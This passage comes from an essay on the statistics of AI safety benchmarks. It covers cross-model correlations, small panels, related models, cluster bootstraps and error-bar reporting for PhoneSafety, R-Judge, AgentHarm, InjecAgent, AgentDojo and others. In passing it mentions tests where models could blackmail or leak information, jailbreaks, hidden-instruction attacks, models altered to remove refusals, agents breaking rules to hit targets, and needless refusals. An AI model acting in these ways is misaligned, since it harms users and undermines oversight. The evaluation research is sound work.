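| Taking any relevant action | Without AutoGLM | 0.79 (0.09 to 0.97) | 0.74 | 0.07 |

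The contrast between the correlations of 0.24 and 0.91 is central to the paper's argument. With all eight models, *Williams's test*, a standard way to compare two correlations that share a variable, gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the difference. The test assumes normally distributed data, which is doubtful with an outlier as extreme as AutoGLM. Without AutoGLM, the correlations are 0.71 and 0.79, the p-value is about 0.6, and the larger correlation becomes the smaller one under Spearman's measure.

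A general conclusion about capability and safety shouldn't depend on whether the panel includes one weak agent. Still, 0.71 isn't necessarily the right answer. AutoGLM's scores are valid, Tang and colleagues wanted a panel with a broad range of capability, and letting analysts drop the most inconvenient model after seeing the results makes it easy to get the result they want.

One of the paper's own tests leaves out AutoGLM, because AutoGLM has no conditional safety score on the 102 cases where both the safe and the unsafe actions are taps. Among the other seven models, conditional safety on these cases has a rank correlation of 0.88 with success on ordinary tasks (permutation p = 0.015). The 102 cases leave out nearly all the cases that test refusal of harmful instructions, which is where MobileAgent, MAI-UI and GELab-Zero did worst. More capable models may therefore make safer choices in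 some kinds of situation but not in others, and a single correlation coefficient over all 684 cases can't show this difference.

The result also depends on the choice of safety measure. Success on ordinary tasks has a Pearson correlation of 0.62 with the plain safe-action rate and a Spearman correlation of 0.74 (p ≈ 0.04). Tang and colleagues have a good reason to prefer conditional safety here, since an agent that often fails to act will have a low safe-action rate however careful it is.

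### Evidence in PhoneSafety besides the correlations

Tang and colleagues call the correlations descriptive and plot all eight points, so a reader can see that AutoGLM is alone at the edge of the chart. When they counted the 98 requests to the user as safe, the correlations changed little, from 0.906 to 0.873 and from 0.239 to 0.192.

Their claim that doing nothing useful reflects inability also has experimental support. They took 200 cases and removed the screenshot, which left the agent only the instruction and the history of earlier actions. Across five models, the average rate of doing nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and the average unsafe rate fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. The rate of doing nothing useful rose in every model, by 34 to 50 points. This is better evidence than a correlation of 0.906 because each model is compared with itself and only the input changes, so differences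 between developers, model sizes or training methods can't explain the result. Removing the history raised the average rate of doing nothing useful only to 40.6%, and GPT-5.5's rate fell slightly.

The same experiment offers some support for separating capability from safe choice. The published rates imply that without the screenshot, conditional safety rose by three to six points in four of the five models, though it fell by 15 points in Kimi 2.5. Removing most of an agent's ability to act didn't generally make its remaining actions less safe. The comparison is imperfect because the agents acted in far fewer cases without the screenshot, probably those where the instruction alone made the risk obvious.

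The paper's weaker claim is that more capable models aren't always safer. One clear counterexample, such as MobileAgent 3.5, is enough to show this without a correlation.

### Why a non-significant correlation doesn't show that there is no relation

PhoneSafety's correlation of 0.239 between capability and safety has a p-value above 0.05, but this isn't evidence that the two are unrelated. In an abstract that Gelman (2017) posted on his blog, Amrhein, Korner-Nievergelt and Roth advise using the estimate and its interval to see which effect sizes are possible. For PhoneSafety, the interval runs from −0.56 to 0.81. A study this small would usually give a non-significant result even if the true correlation were 0.5.

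Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) have this problem in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, which tests 11 models. They trained each model by rewarding it for pleasing simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do things that would harm them. They then measured how much more harmfully the model treated those users than the others. In three training environments, they correlated this gap with the models' earlier scores on seven safety benchmarks. They conclude that most of the benchmarks "do not predict" which models will become harmful.

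One reported result is a Spearman correlation of 0.07, across 11 models, between a jailbreak benchmark and harmful behaviour in an advice-giving environment. Bonett and Wright's formula gives a 95% interval of −0.55 to 0.64, so the benchmark might be a useful predictor, useless or misleading. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, a test on 11 models would reach significance only about 31% of the time.

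Their positive finding is stronger. Models that scored as less sycophantic beforehand (less inclined to echo a user's opinions) behaved much less harmfully in the advice environment, with a correlation of −0.87. This would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 21 correlations. Eshuijs and colleagues call sycophancy the only exception, but their table also lists a discrimination benchmark as significant in two environments, with correlations of −0.64 and 0.65. The opposite signs suggest that these could be chance results, and we would expect about one false positive among 21 tests at the 5% level, but they can't be dismissed as non-significant.

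To support a claim of no relation, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*. Before seeing the data, she chooses the smallest correlation that would matter in practice. She then tests whether the true correlation is both below that value and above its negative. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those two limits.

Suppose a researcher decides that any correlation between −0.3 and 0.3 is too weak to matter. PhoneSafety's 90% interval runs from −0.46 to 0.75, well beyond that range, so it can't show that the correlation is that weak. No panel of eight models could, because even an observed correlation of zero would have a 90% interval of −0.63 to 0.63. She would need at least 32 models to have any chance of showing it, and about 93 for an 80% chance if the true correlation were zero. These numbers again assume that the models are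 a random sample. If she reports the coefficient purely as a description, she can say that it was small in her panel, but she can't claim that capability doesn't predict safety.

Chu and colleagues defend their null results more thoroughly than most. They compared benchmark repositories with other repositories on eight measures and found no significant difference on four of them. They calculated that their tests had 82% power to detect a difference of 0.33 on *Cliff's delta*, a scale from −1 to 1 on which 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. The power calculation is useful, but the confidence intervals are more informative. For code complexity, the 95% interval is −0.30 to 0.20, which rules out a difference of 0.33 in either direction. For maintainability, it is −0.39 to 0.11, which includes −0.33, so a difference of that size remains possible. The tests had the same power for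 both measures, so only the intervals show that the evidence against a sizeable difference is stronger for code complexity.

### Too few models and noisy scores

A correlation across models is uncertain for two reasons. The set of models tested may be too small to represent other models, and each model's score may be inaccurate because it comes from a limited number of cases and runs. Running more test cases reduces only the uncertainty in the scores.

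Noise in the scores usually pulls a correlation towards zero. If the errors in the two scores are independent of each other,

observed r ≈ true r × √( Rₓ × Rᵧ )

where "true r" is the correlation the same models would have with error-free scores. Rₓ and Rᵧ are the *reliabilities* of the two scores, meaning the share of the variance across models that comes from real differences between them. Suppose a panel consists of very similar models and half the variance in their safety scores is noise. A true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as about 0.8 × √0.5 = 0.57, and a larger test set would bring it back up.

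Measurement error barely weakens the correlation in PhoneSafety. Conditional safety has a standard deviation of 26 points across its models, while the standard errors of the individual scores are only about 1.5 to 3.4 points if the cases are independent. Even with a design effect of 2.2 for clustering by app, the reliability is about 0.98, and the scores on ordinary tasks are about as reliable. Perfect measurement would raise the correlation from 0.239 to about 0.244. If Tang and colleagues had run a million cases instead of 684, the interval from −0.56 to 0.81 would hardly have changed, because it would still come from eight models.

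Rank correlations can be more fragile than Pearson's r, since a tiny difference in score can change a rank. Claude leads MobileAgent by only 0.2 points on ordinary tasks, and that lead may depend on the wider tapping distance that Tang and colleagues allowed for Claude. If the two swapped places, Spearman's ρ would fall from 0.61 to 0.47, while Pearson's r would barely change. More test cases would make such close rankings depend less on chance, but they wouldn't show which tapping distance is fair.

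An interval around a correlation may reflect noise in each model's score or uncertainty from the choice of models, and readers need to know which. Eshuijs and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.84 between model size and harmful behaviour in a therapy-style environment, with a bootstrap interval of −0.84 to −0.58. Bonett and Wright's formula gives an interval more than twice as wide for 11 models, from −0.97 to −0.39. Eshuijs and colleagues trained every model three times and present their interval as a check on robustness across those training runs, so it probably reflects noise in the scores more than the choice of models. If so, it suggests that retraining the same 11 models would give a similar correlation, but not that 11 other models would.

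## What happened when safety benchmarks were compared on more models

The interval of −0.56 to 0.81 for PhoneSafety's correlation assumes that the eight models are independent, but many models in safety studies are closely related. Companies release several sizes of a model trained on much the same data, and other developers adapt one company's model into dozens of new ones. Testing a second model with nearly the same strengths and weaknesses as the first adds little information about models in general.

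### Related models as data points

A panel of models can be less varied than it looks. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings from 15 capability benchmarks across 11 models. It used models from "four distinct development lineages" to limit bias from any one family. But nine of the 11 models, which make up three of the four lineages, are versions of Alibaba's Qwen or Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. The other two are versions of Meta's Llama.

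Biologists have a similar problem when they test whether two traits are correlated across species. Related species inherit traits from common ancestors, so an analyst can't treat them as independent draws. Felsenstein (1985) gave the classic account in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*. In his example, there are two groups of close relatives, and the groups' ancestors differed in both traits. The traits are unrelated within each group, yet plotting all the species together shows a strong correlation.

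The same thing can happen with two AI developers. Suppose each releases four models with these invented scores:

| Developer | Capability scores | Safe-action rates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 68, 68, 72, 72 | 78, 82, 78, 82 |
| B | 48, 48, 52, 52 | 38, 42, 38, 42 |

Capability and safety are unrelated within each developer's models, but the correlation across all eight models is 0.98. Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of 0.87 to 0.996, which is far too narrow because the whole pattern comes from one difference between two developers. Two points always lie on a straight line, so if developer A's models had been the less safe ones, the correlation would have been about −0.98.

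### Correlated errors between models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar real models' errors are. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the one with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

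On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement between models, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. On the 71-model leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

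κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The correction matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will choose the same option on about 81% of four-option questions. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, κ is about 0.52. Goel and colleagues also use the probability each model gives to every option, which shows whether two models differ slightly or completely.

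Models can share errors without sharing ancestry. Some questions have a wrong answer that any model is likely to choose, and if the answer key is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the correct answer. Models that share errors on individual questions may also differ in their overall safety scores, which are what matter for a correlation across models.

Wang and colleagues, who reran InjecAgent on 22 models, provide more direct evidence. They also gave a larger group of models two other safety tests. One puts the model in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information, and the other uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. After an adjustment for capability, differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the variation in safety ranks on the blackmail and leaking test and 57% on the jailbreak test,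 among 33 models from seven developers. Models from the same developer therefore tend to have similar safety scores even when their capability differs.

### Resampling whole developers

A *cluster bootstrap* can account for this. The analyst repeatedly draws whole developers, rather than individual models, at random with replacement, and recalculates the correlation using all their models. The middle 95% of these correlations gives the 95% confidence interval.

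With the two invented developers, half of all draws contain the same developer twice and give a correlation of zero. The other half give 0.98, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.98, compared with 0.87 to 0.996 from Fisher's formula. Two developers are too few for a trustworthy interval, but the width of this one does show how little can be concluded from the data.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to a correlation of +0.72 between two safety measures across 19 models from eight developers. Drawing eight developers with replacement gives only 6,435 distinct combinations, so they could cover every one, and the resulting interval was +0.17 to +0.97. A formula that treats the 19 models as independent gives a narrower interval of about +0.34 to +0.90.

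Resampling developers doesn't always change an interval much. For a difference of +0.59 between two correlations, the interval changed from [+0.07, +1.10] to [0.00, +1.10], so it no longer excluded zero. For another difference, of −1.00, the interval narrowed slightly, from [−1.48, −0.49] to [−1.49, −0.59]. Eight developers are few for this method, so its intervals may be too narrow.

The method also depends on knowing which models are related. For the panel in *Benchmark²*, resampling by developer would count DeepSeek's versions of Qwen as separate from Alibaba's, while resampling by base model would leave only two groups. Some links may not be public. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

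Researchers can try to infer family trees from the models' outputs. *LLM DNA* (2025) uses a tree-building method from biology. Its tree, built without release dates, generally recovers the order in which model families developed. But such estimates depend on the method. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares its own similarity measure with PhyloLM, which treats prompts as genes and the first four characters of each reply as gene variants. Across 30 models, the two methods ranked pairs of models differently.

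### How the choice of models changes a correlation

A correlation also depends on how varied the panel is. Suppose safety rises by β points for each point of capability, plus unrelated variation with standard deviation σₑ. If capability has a standard deviation of σₓ across the panel, then

r = βσₓ / √(β²σₓ² + σₑ²)

With β = 1 and σₑ = 10, a panel of models whose capability scores have a standard deviation of 20 points gives a correlation of 0.89. A panel of leading models with a standard deviation of 5 points gives 0.45. The relation between capability and safety is the same in both panels, so two studies can report very different correlations without either being wrong.

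Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) showed in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* that whether benchmarks appear to agree depends on choices in the analysis, including which models are compared and how many. They also introduced BenchBench, a software package for testing agreement between benchmarks.

In the same year, Ren, Basart and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely matched their rankings on a general capability score. They warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

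Later work supports this for some safety measures but not for others. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Ignoring sign, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark, but by an average of only 0.04.

Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between R-Judge and the knowledge test MMLU depended on how R-Judge was scored. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each record is safe. Across 20 models, MMLU scores had a rank correlation of +0.71 with *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, but only +0.16 with *specificity*, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe.

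### A trade-off that disappeared

Wang and colleagues had also seen an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes when asked to do it. Across the first seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a rank correlation of −0.64, so models that raised fewer false alarms about other agents seemed more likely to carry out harmful tasks themselves. When the panel grew to 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

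The correlation of −0.64 correctly described the seven models but was not strong evidence about others. Bonett and Wright's formula gives it a 95% interval of −0.95 to 0.31, which includes +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Chance alone would produce about the same share, since 27% of all possible orderings of seven models give a correlation that strong.

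The results from 18 models don't show that the two measures are unrelated either. The same formula gives an interval of −0.45 to 0.48, and a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.62 or stronger. The result also depends on which companies are included. Recalculating from the published scores gives a correlation of −0.22 without OpenAI's six models and 0.39 without Meta's three.

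As with PhoneSafety, more test cases would have helped very little. Wang and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark's cases into two halves and compared the models' scores on the two halves. After a standard correction for each half having fewer cases than the full benchmark, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.96 for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

Several other correlations changed as the panel grew. The third row is adjusted for capability.

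| Measures compared | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | +0.85 (9) | +0.16 (20) |
| R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail or leaking | +0.41 (18) | +0.23 (25) |
| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Capability and resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21) | +0.34 (41) |

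Four of the five correlations moved towards zero. Researchers are more likely to follow up correlations that look strong, and these usually look strong partly by chance, so some shrinkage is to be expected. A weak correlation can also grow, as in the last row.

These changes are uncertain too. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking was −0.44 in the original 21 models and +0.07 in the 19 new ones. Although older and newer models appear to differ, the interval for the change from 21 to 40 models runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so the data are compatible with no change. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that the new estimate would fall between −0.20 and +0.25, but its interval included −0.44, which they had expected it to exclude.

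### Correlations within each developer

Felsenstein's remedy was to compare closely related species with each other, because any difference between them must have arisen after they separated. A rough equivalent for AI is to calculate the correlation separately for each developer's models. Wang and colleagues did this for the six developers with at least four models each.

| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
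|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |

None of the 12 correlations passes the permutation threshold for its number of models, including Mistral's perfect −1.00. The averages, weighted by the number of models, are −0.14 and +0.26. The table does not support a general rule that more capable models are safer or less safe. It is also too imprecise to show that developers differ, for example that OpenAI and Anthropic make their better models safer while Mistral does the reverse.

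### A correlation that held up better

The +0.72 used to illustrate the cluster bootstrap was the strongest result in Wang and colleagues' study. It is the correlation between AgentHarm safety and jailbreak resistance, adjusted for capability. They ranked the 19 models on both safety measures and on capability, which combined MMLU with the science test GPQA. They then predicted each safety rank from the capability rank and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted ranks. This *partial correlation* measures whether models that are safer on one test than their capability predicts also tend to be safer than predicted on the other.

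The permutation p-value was 0.0005, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all nine comparisons of this type. Wang and colleagues don't claim the correction's protection against false positives, because they added tests after seeing earlier results. The developer-level interval excludes zero, but its lower end, +0.17, would be a weak correlation. Both benchmarks used OpenAI models as judges, which could have raised the correlation, but replacing AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate judged by a Google model lowered it only to +0.67.

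Missing results are a bigger weakness, because two models had no usable AgentHarm score. Wang and colleagues tried every combination of possible scores for them, in steps of 0.01, and the correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78. But when they set both scores to 0.90, the developer-level interval widened to run from −0.22 to +0.90.

Two tests of harmful compliance probably agree fairly well, which is less surprising than a link between different kinds of safety would be. The correlation between AgentHarm safety and avoiding blackmail or leaking was only +0.13.

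A result can also look stable within one panel without having been tested on new models. Across 20 models, capability correlated at +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail or leaking, which gives the difference of −1.00 mentioned above. That difference stayed between −0.90 and −1.16 when Wang and colleagues left out any one developer, and it was negative in every random subset of ten models. But all these checks reuse the same 20 models. With new models, the correlation with avoiding blackmail or leaking weakened to −0.16. Nobody ran the customer-service tasks on the new models, so the difference remains untested on them.

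### Twelve models on four agent benchmarks

Several studies have compared whether safety benchmarks rank models in the same order. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 recent models on AgentHarm and on two tests of hidden instructions, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. They also used published scores from ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a performance target.

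To measure agreement among all four rankings, they used *Kendall's W*. Add up each model's ranks on the k benchmarks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. For n models without ties,

W = 12S / ( k²(n³ − n) )

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical. If the rankings from k benchmarks are unrelated, W averages 1/k, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks. The average Spearman correlation over all pairs of benchmarks is (kW − 1)/(k − 1).

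Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the 11 models with complete results, which corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2, and conclude that there is no evidence of agreement. None of the six pairwise tests was significant after Holm's correction. The strongest correlation, a Kendall's τ of −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, had a p-value of 0.016, above the threshold of 0.0083. This τ also depends heavily on individual models. Recalculated from the published scores, it is about −0.77 without Gemini 3.1 Pro and −0.44 without Grok 4.20.

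Ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it added almost nothing to the comparison. When tied models share a rank, the published scores give a W of about 0.19, still below the average for unrelated rankings.

A more serious question is whether the AgentDojo scores are correct. In the reported scores, hidden instructions succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 40% of the time against Grok, the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. Li and colleagues attribute this to very capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones, and note that the models' order was similar across four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces. An error that affected every workplace, such as a reversed label, would leave the order just as similar. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but one could change the conclusion. If the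 AgentDojo ranking were reversed, W would be about 0.56 and the p-value about 0.01, which would be significant evidence that the benchmarks agree.

Some disagreements between benchmarks don't involve AgentDojo. Llama 4 Maverick followed hidden instructions in 42% of InjecAgent cases, far more than any other model, yet it had the second-lowest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench, at 16%. A model can therefore do badly on one safety benchmark and well on another, but we can't conclude from these results that the benchmarks are unrelated across models in general.

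### Thirteen models under different prompts and scorers

The 13-model study by Khan and Hadfield-Menell found more agreement, at least about the highest- and lowest-ranked models. They swapped the benchmarks' prompts as well as their scorers and ranked the models under each combination, leaving out the scorer that counts almost any answer as unsafe. The ranks of the six models at the top and bottom had standard deviations of at most 0.78 places, compared with 1.3 to 2.6 places for the seven in the middle.

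The choice of models partly explains this. Three of the 13 were "abliterated", meaning altered to remove their tendency to refuse. Two of these stayed among the four least safe in every combination. Almost any reasonable scorer would rank such a model near the bottom. Ranks at the extremes also have less room to move, since the safest model can only fall. Stable extremes are therefore weak evidence that the benchmarks would agree about a more typical set of models.

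The changes in the middle of the ranking are more informative because they were observed directly. Every scorer received the same replies to the same prompts, so any change in rank came from the scoring. A middle rank under one scorer may therefore not hold under another, regardless of what population the 13 models represent.

The study also tested whether benchmarks agree on particular kinds of harm. For each kind, it compared the average rank correlation between different benchmarks with the average correlation between that harm and other harms within the same benchmark.

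| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The first three differences are far too small to interpret with 13 models, and the abliterated models probably raise all the correlations by widening the range of safety. The gap for privacy is much larger and fits what the researchers found when they read the replies that scorers disagreed on. Some scorers marked an explanation of how a data breach exposes personal information as unsafe, while others marked a reply as unsafe only if it gave step-by-step instructions. These disagreements add to the evidence from the correlation that benchmarks define privacy harms differently.

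Khan and Hadfield-Menell also found that changing the scorer moved unsafe rates more than changing the prompts did, but they call this result only suggestive. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 when the prompts changed, but the scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and the p-value was 0.05. The test also treats the models as independent, although nine of them are altered or further-trained versions of other models.

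### Fifty-three models and 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues have the best evidence on whether safety benchmarks agree, because they tested 53 models from 31 families and resampled whole families to calculate intervals for the correlations. They grouped 56 benchmarks by what each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, then removed eight that barely separated the models or depended too much on answer format.

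Capability benchmarks in the same group ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks often did not. The average rank correlation within groups was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. Correlations between individual benchmarks for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content were often near zero or negative.

The panel was split at October 2024 to check whether older models were responsible. The first two rows below are average rank correlations or differences between them. The other two show how much more strongly a benchmark correlates with a different group than with its own.

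| Result | All 53 models | 27 older | 26 newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among capability benchmarks minus agreement among safety benchmarks | +0.29 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
| Correlation between refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test: reasoning group minus bias group | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals: best capability group minus own group | −0.52 | −0.38 | −0.36 |

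Eight of the nine main results from Desai and colleagues met their own criteria in both halves of the set of models. For the exception, OR-Bench, the estimates stayed clearly negative, but with about half the models the intervals now included zero. The researchers rightly treat this as a loss of statistical power, not a reversal. Because the two halves share no models, this is a stronger check than drawing overlapping subsets, although some developers appear in both.

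The finding that capability benchmarks correlate with each other more strongly than safety benchmarks do is therefore well supported for this kind of panel, but the cause is less clear. The open models range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the wide range of ability that comes with this raises correlations among capability benchmarks. Apart from summarisation, capability benchmarks in different groups correlated as strongly as those in the same group, so much of their agreement may reflect general ability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't adjust for general ability. They also warn that safety benchmarks may agree weakly without being bad, because a word like "bias" can cover several different things.

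The scoring method explains some of the pattern. Two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if both used an AI judge, and this predicted agreement better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. Bias in the judges may contribute to this agreement, since Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy.

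### Conclusions that don't depend on the size of the panel

Some of the firmest findings in these studies don't use a correlation at all. R-Judge's main score is *F1*, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record. If a share π of the records is unsafe, its verdicts are correct with frequency π, so

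F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, the proportion of unsafe records, π, is 0.527, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this program beat five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The flaw is in the F1 formula, so testing more models would not remove it.

Individual models also show that one safety score can't replace another. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, with a score of 0.89, but it had the worst specificity on R-Judge, at 0.04, meaning it labelled 96% of harmless records unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect a lack of skill, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

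## What checklists, standards and developers ask for and report

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires every paper, including benchmark papers, to have a checklist with a question about error bars. It wants authors to state what their error bars cover, but it doesn't decide which rate a benchmark should estimate. Many developers and evaluators outside the conference don't state what their error bars cover.

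### The NeurIPS question on error bars

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026), a study of how much randomness helps models solve problems, includes a completed copy of the checklist. Authors filling it in must state whether they report "error bars suitably and correctly defined" or other appropriate information about statistical significance. They should answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support their main claims.

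Under the guidelines, authors should name the source of variability that the error bars capture, explain how they calculated the bars, and state their assumptions, such as normally distributed errors. They should also say whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. A bar of one standard error is acceptable if they label it as such. If they haven't checked that the errors are normally distributed, they should label a bar twice as long "2-sigma" rather than a 96% interval, because "2-sigma" describes only the bar's length and not its coverage.

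Authors should also avoid symmetric error bars that include impossible values, such as negative error rates. The standard interval for Claude Opus 4.6 on PhoneSafety's deceptive screens, −0.4% to 8.2%, would break this rule, but the Wilson interval wouldn't.

The guidelines give four examples of variability: the split between training and test data, a model's starting values, the random choice of some parameter, and the overall run. In 2023 the question gave only one example, the random seed across repeated runs. These examples suit researchers who train a model several times, which may be why Tang and colleagues defended their exact rates by contrasting them with repeated training runs. None clearly describes the choice of benchmark cases. An evaluator can therefore comply by reporting error bars for repeated runs, for new cases or for both, if she states which.

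A "yes" on a checklist doesn't guarantee that readers will easily find the uncertainty information. Orly and colleagues justify their "yes" in one sentence, writing that their paper reports all of this information and explains the calculation, but readers have to go to the appendices for the details.

### How an exact-rate paper can answer

"No" is a proper answer for a paper that reports exact rates. NeurIPS accepts it with a good justification, and gives the example that error bars would take too much computation. "N/A" would be a poor choice because in the neighbouring questions it means that a paper has no experiments.

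PhoneSafety could give a good justification by stating that each percentage is based on one recorded output for each of 684 fixed cases, so it has no sampling error as a description of those outputs, and that the rates aren't estimates for other phone screens. To show how much a rerun might differ, it could also report that the run-to-run standard error of any rate over the 684 cases is at most 1.9 percentage points if the runs are independent. If it also gave the counts and the temperature setting, readers could calculate an interval for another purpose.

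The checklist's first question, on whether a paper's claims match its results, is harder for such a paper. The claims should "reflect how much the results can be expected to generalize to other settings". Under limitations, NeurIPS also encourages authors to consider the scope of their claims if they used only a few data sets or runs. PhoneSafety tested eight models, so its heading "General Capability Does Not Predict Safe Choices" would need to be limited to those models, however Tang and colleagues answered the question on error bars.

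### How often benchmark papers report uncertainty

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences and found that 16.0%, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They narrowed 46,114 articles to 2,189 by keyword and then to 522 with an AI model, and 29 experts screened and coded those 522. For each benchmark, one reviewer described the statistical methods in free text, and a second sorted the description into a standard category.

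The 16.0% has no sampling error as a description of these papers, but it may have coding errors. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement across all the categorical questions averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, this corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time. The review covers benchmarks of every kind, and alignment makes up only 8.1%. Its latest papers are from 2024, the year of Miller's paper, so it can't show whether practice has improved since.

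Bean and colleagues recommend uncertainty estimates for all primary scores. Like Miller, they treat test items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. But only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used it for all of them, so few benchmarks meet the random-sampling assumption behind Miller's formula. Bean and colleagues also don't specify which variation an estimate should cover. In a worked example, they credit a mathematics benchmark for reporting standard deviations over multiple runs, which don't measure the uncertainty from the choice of items.

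*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how 210 safety benchmarks handle the likelihood and severity of harm. For 166 of them (79%), the main or only measure was the share of outputs given a particular yes-or-no label. Benchmarks typically reported this share without a confidence interval.

Yu and colleagues also found that 198 of the 210 (94%) acknowledged uncertainty. A disclaimer was enough to count, whereas the 16% from Bean and colleagues includes only papers that calculated something. Safety researchers who did act on uncertainty mostly checked whether their human or AI labellers agreed. Few ran models several times or varied the prompts. Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat their exact counts as indicative, because the coding was manual.

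Their advice on wording would suit both sides of the dispute. They want authors to write "observed frequency" or "sample proportion" instead of "probability", which invites readers to generalise. To say something about actual use, they multiply a model's failure rate on a type of request by how common that type is among real users' requests. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. With the published estimates of how common each type is, the formula gives about 11 failures per million queries for self-harm and 9,000 for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. (The paper's table lists 1,200 for sexual content, which doesn't match its own formula.)

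Yu and colleagues also suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk, but this can't be right in general. A benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests will usually produce far more failures per query than ordinary use, as their own calculation shows.

One group that gives advice on uncertainty doesn't always follow it. The group built a small benchmark of teenagers' mental-health conversations and published its main results as averages over three runs, without intervals in the table. The AI evaluator that labelled the replies had agreed exactly with an expert on 23 of 30 items (77%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 59% to 88%).

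### NIST's draft practices

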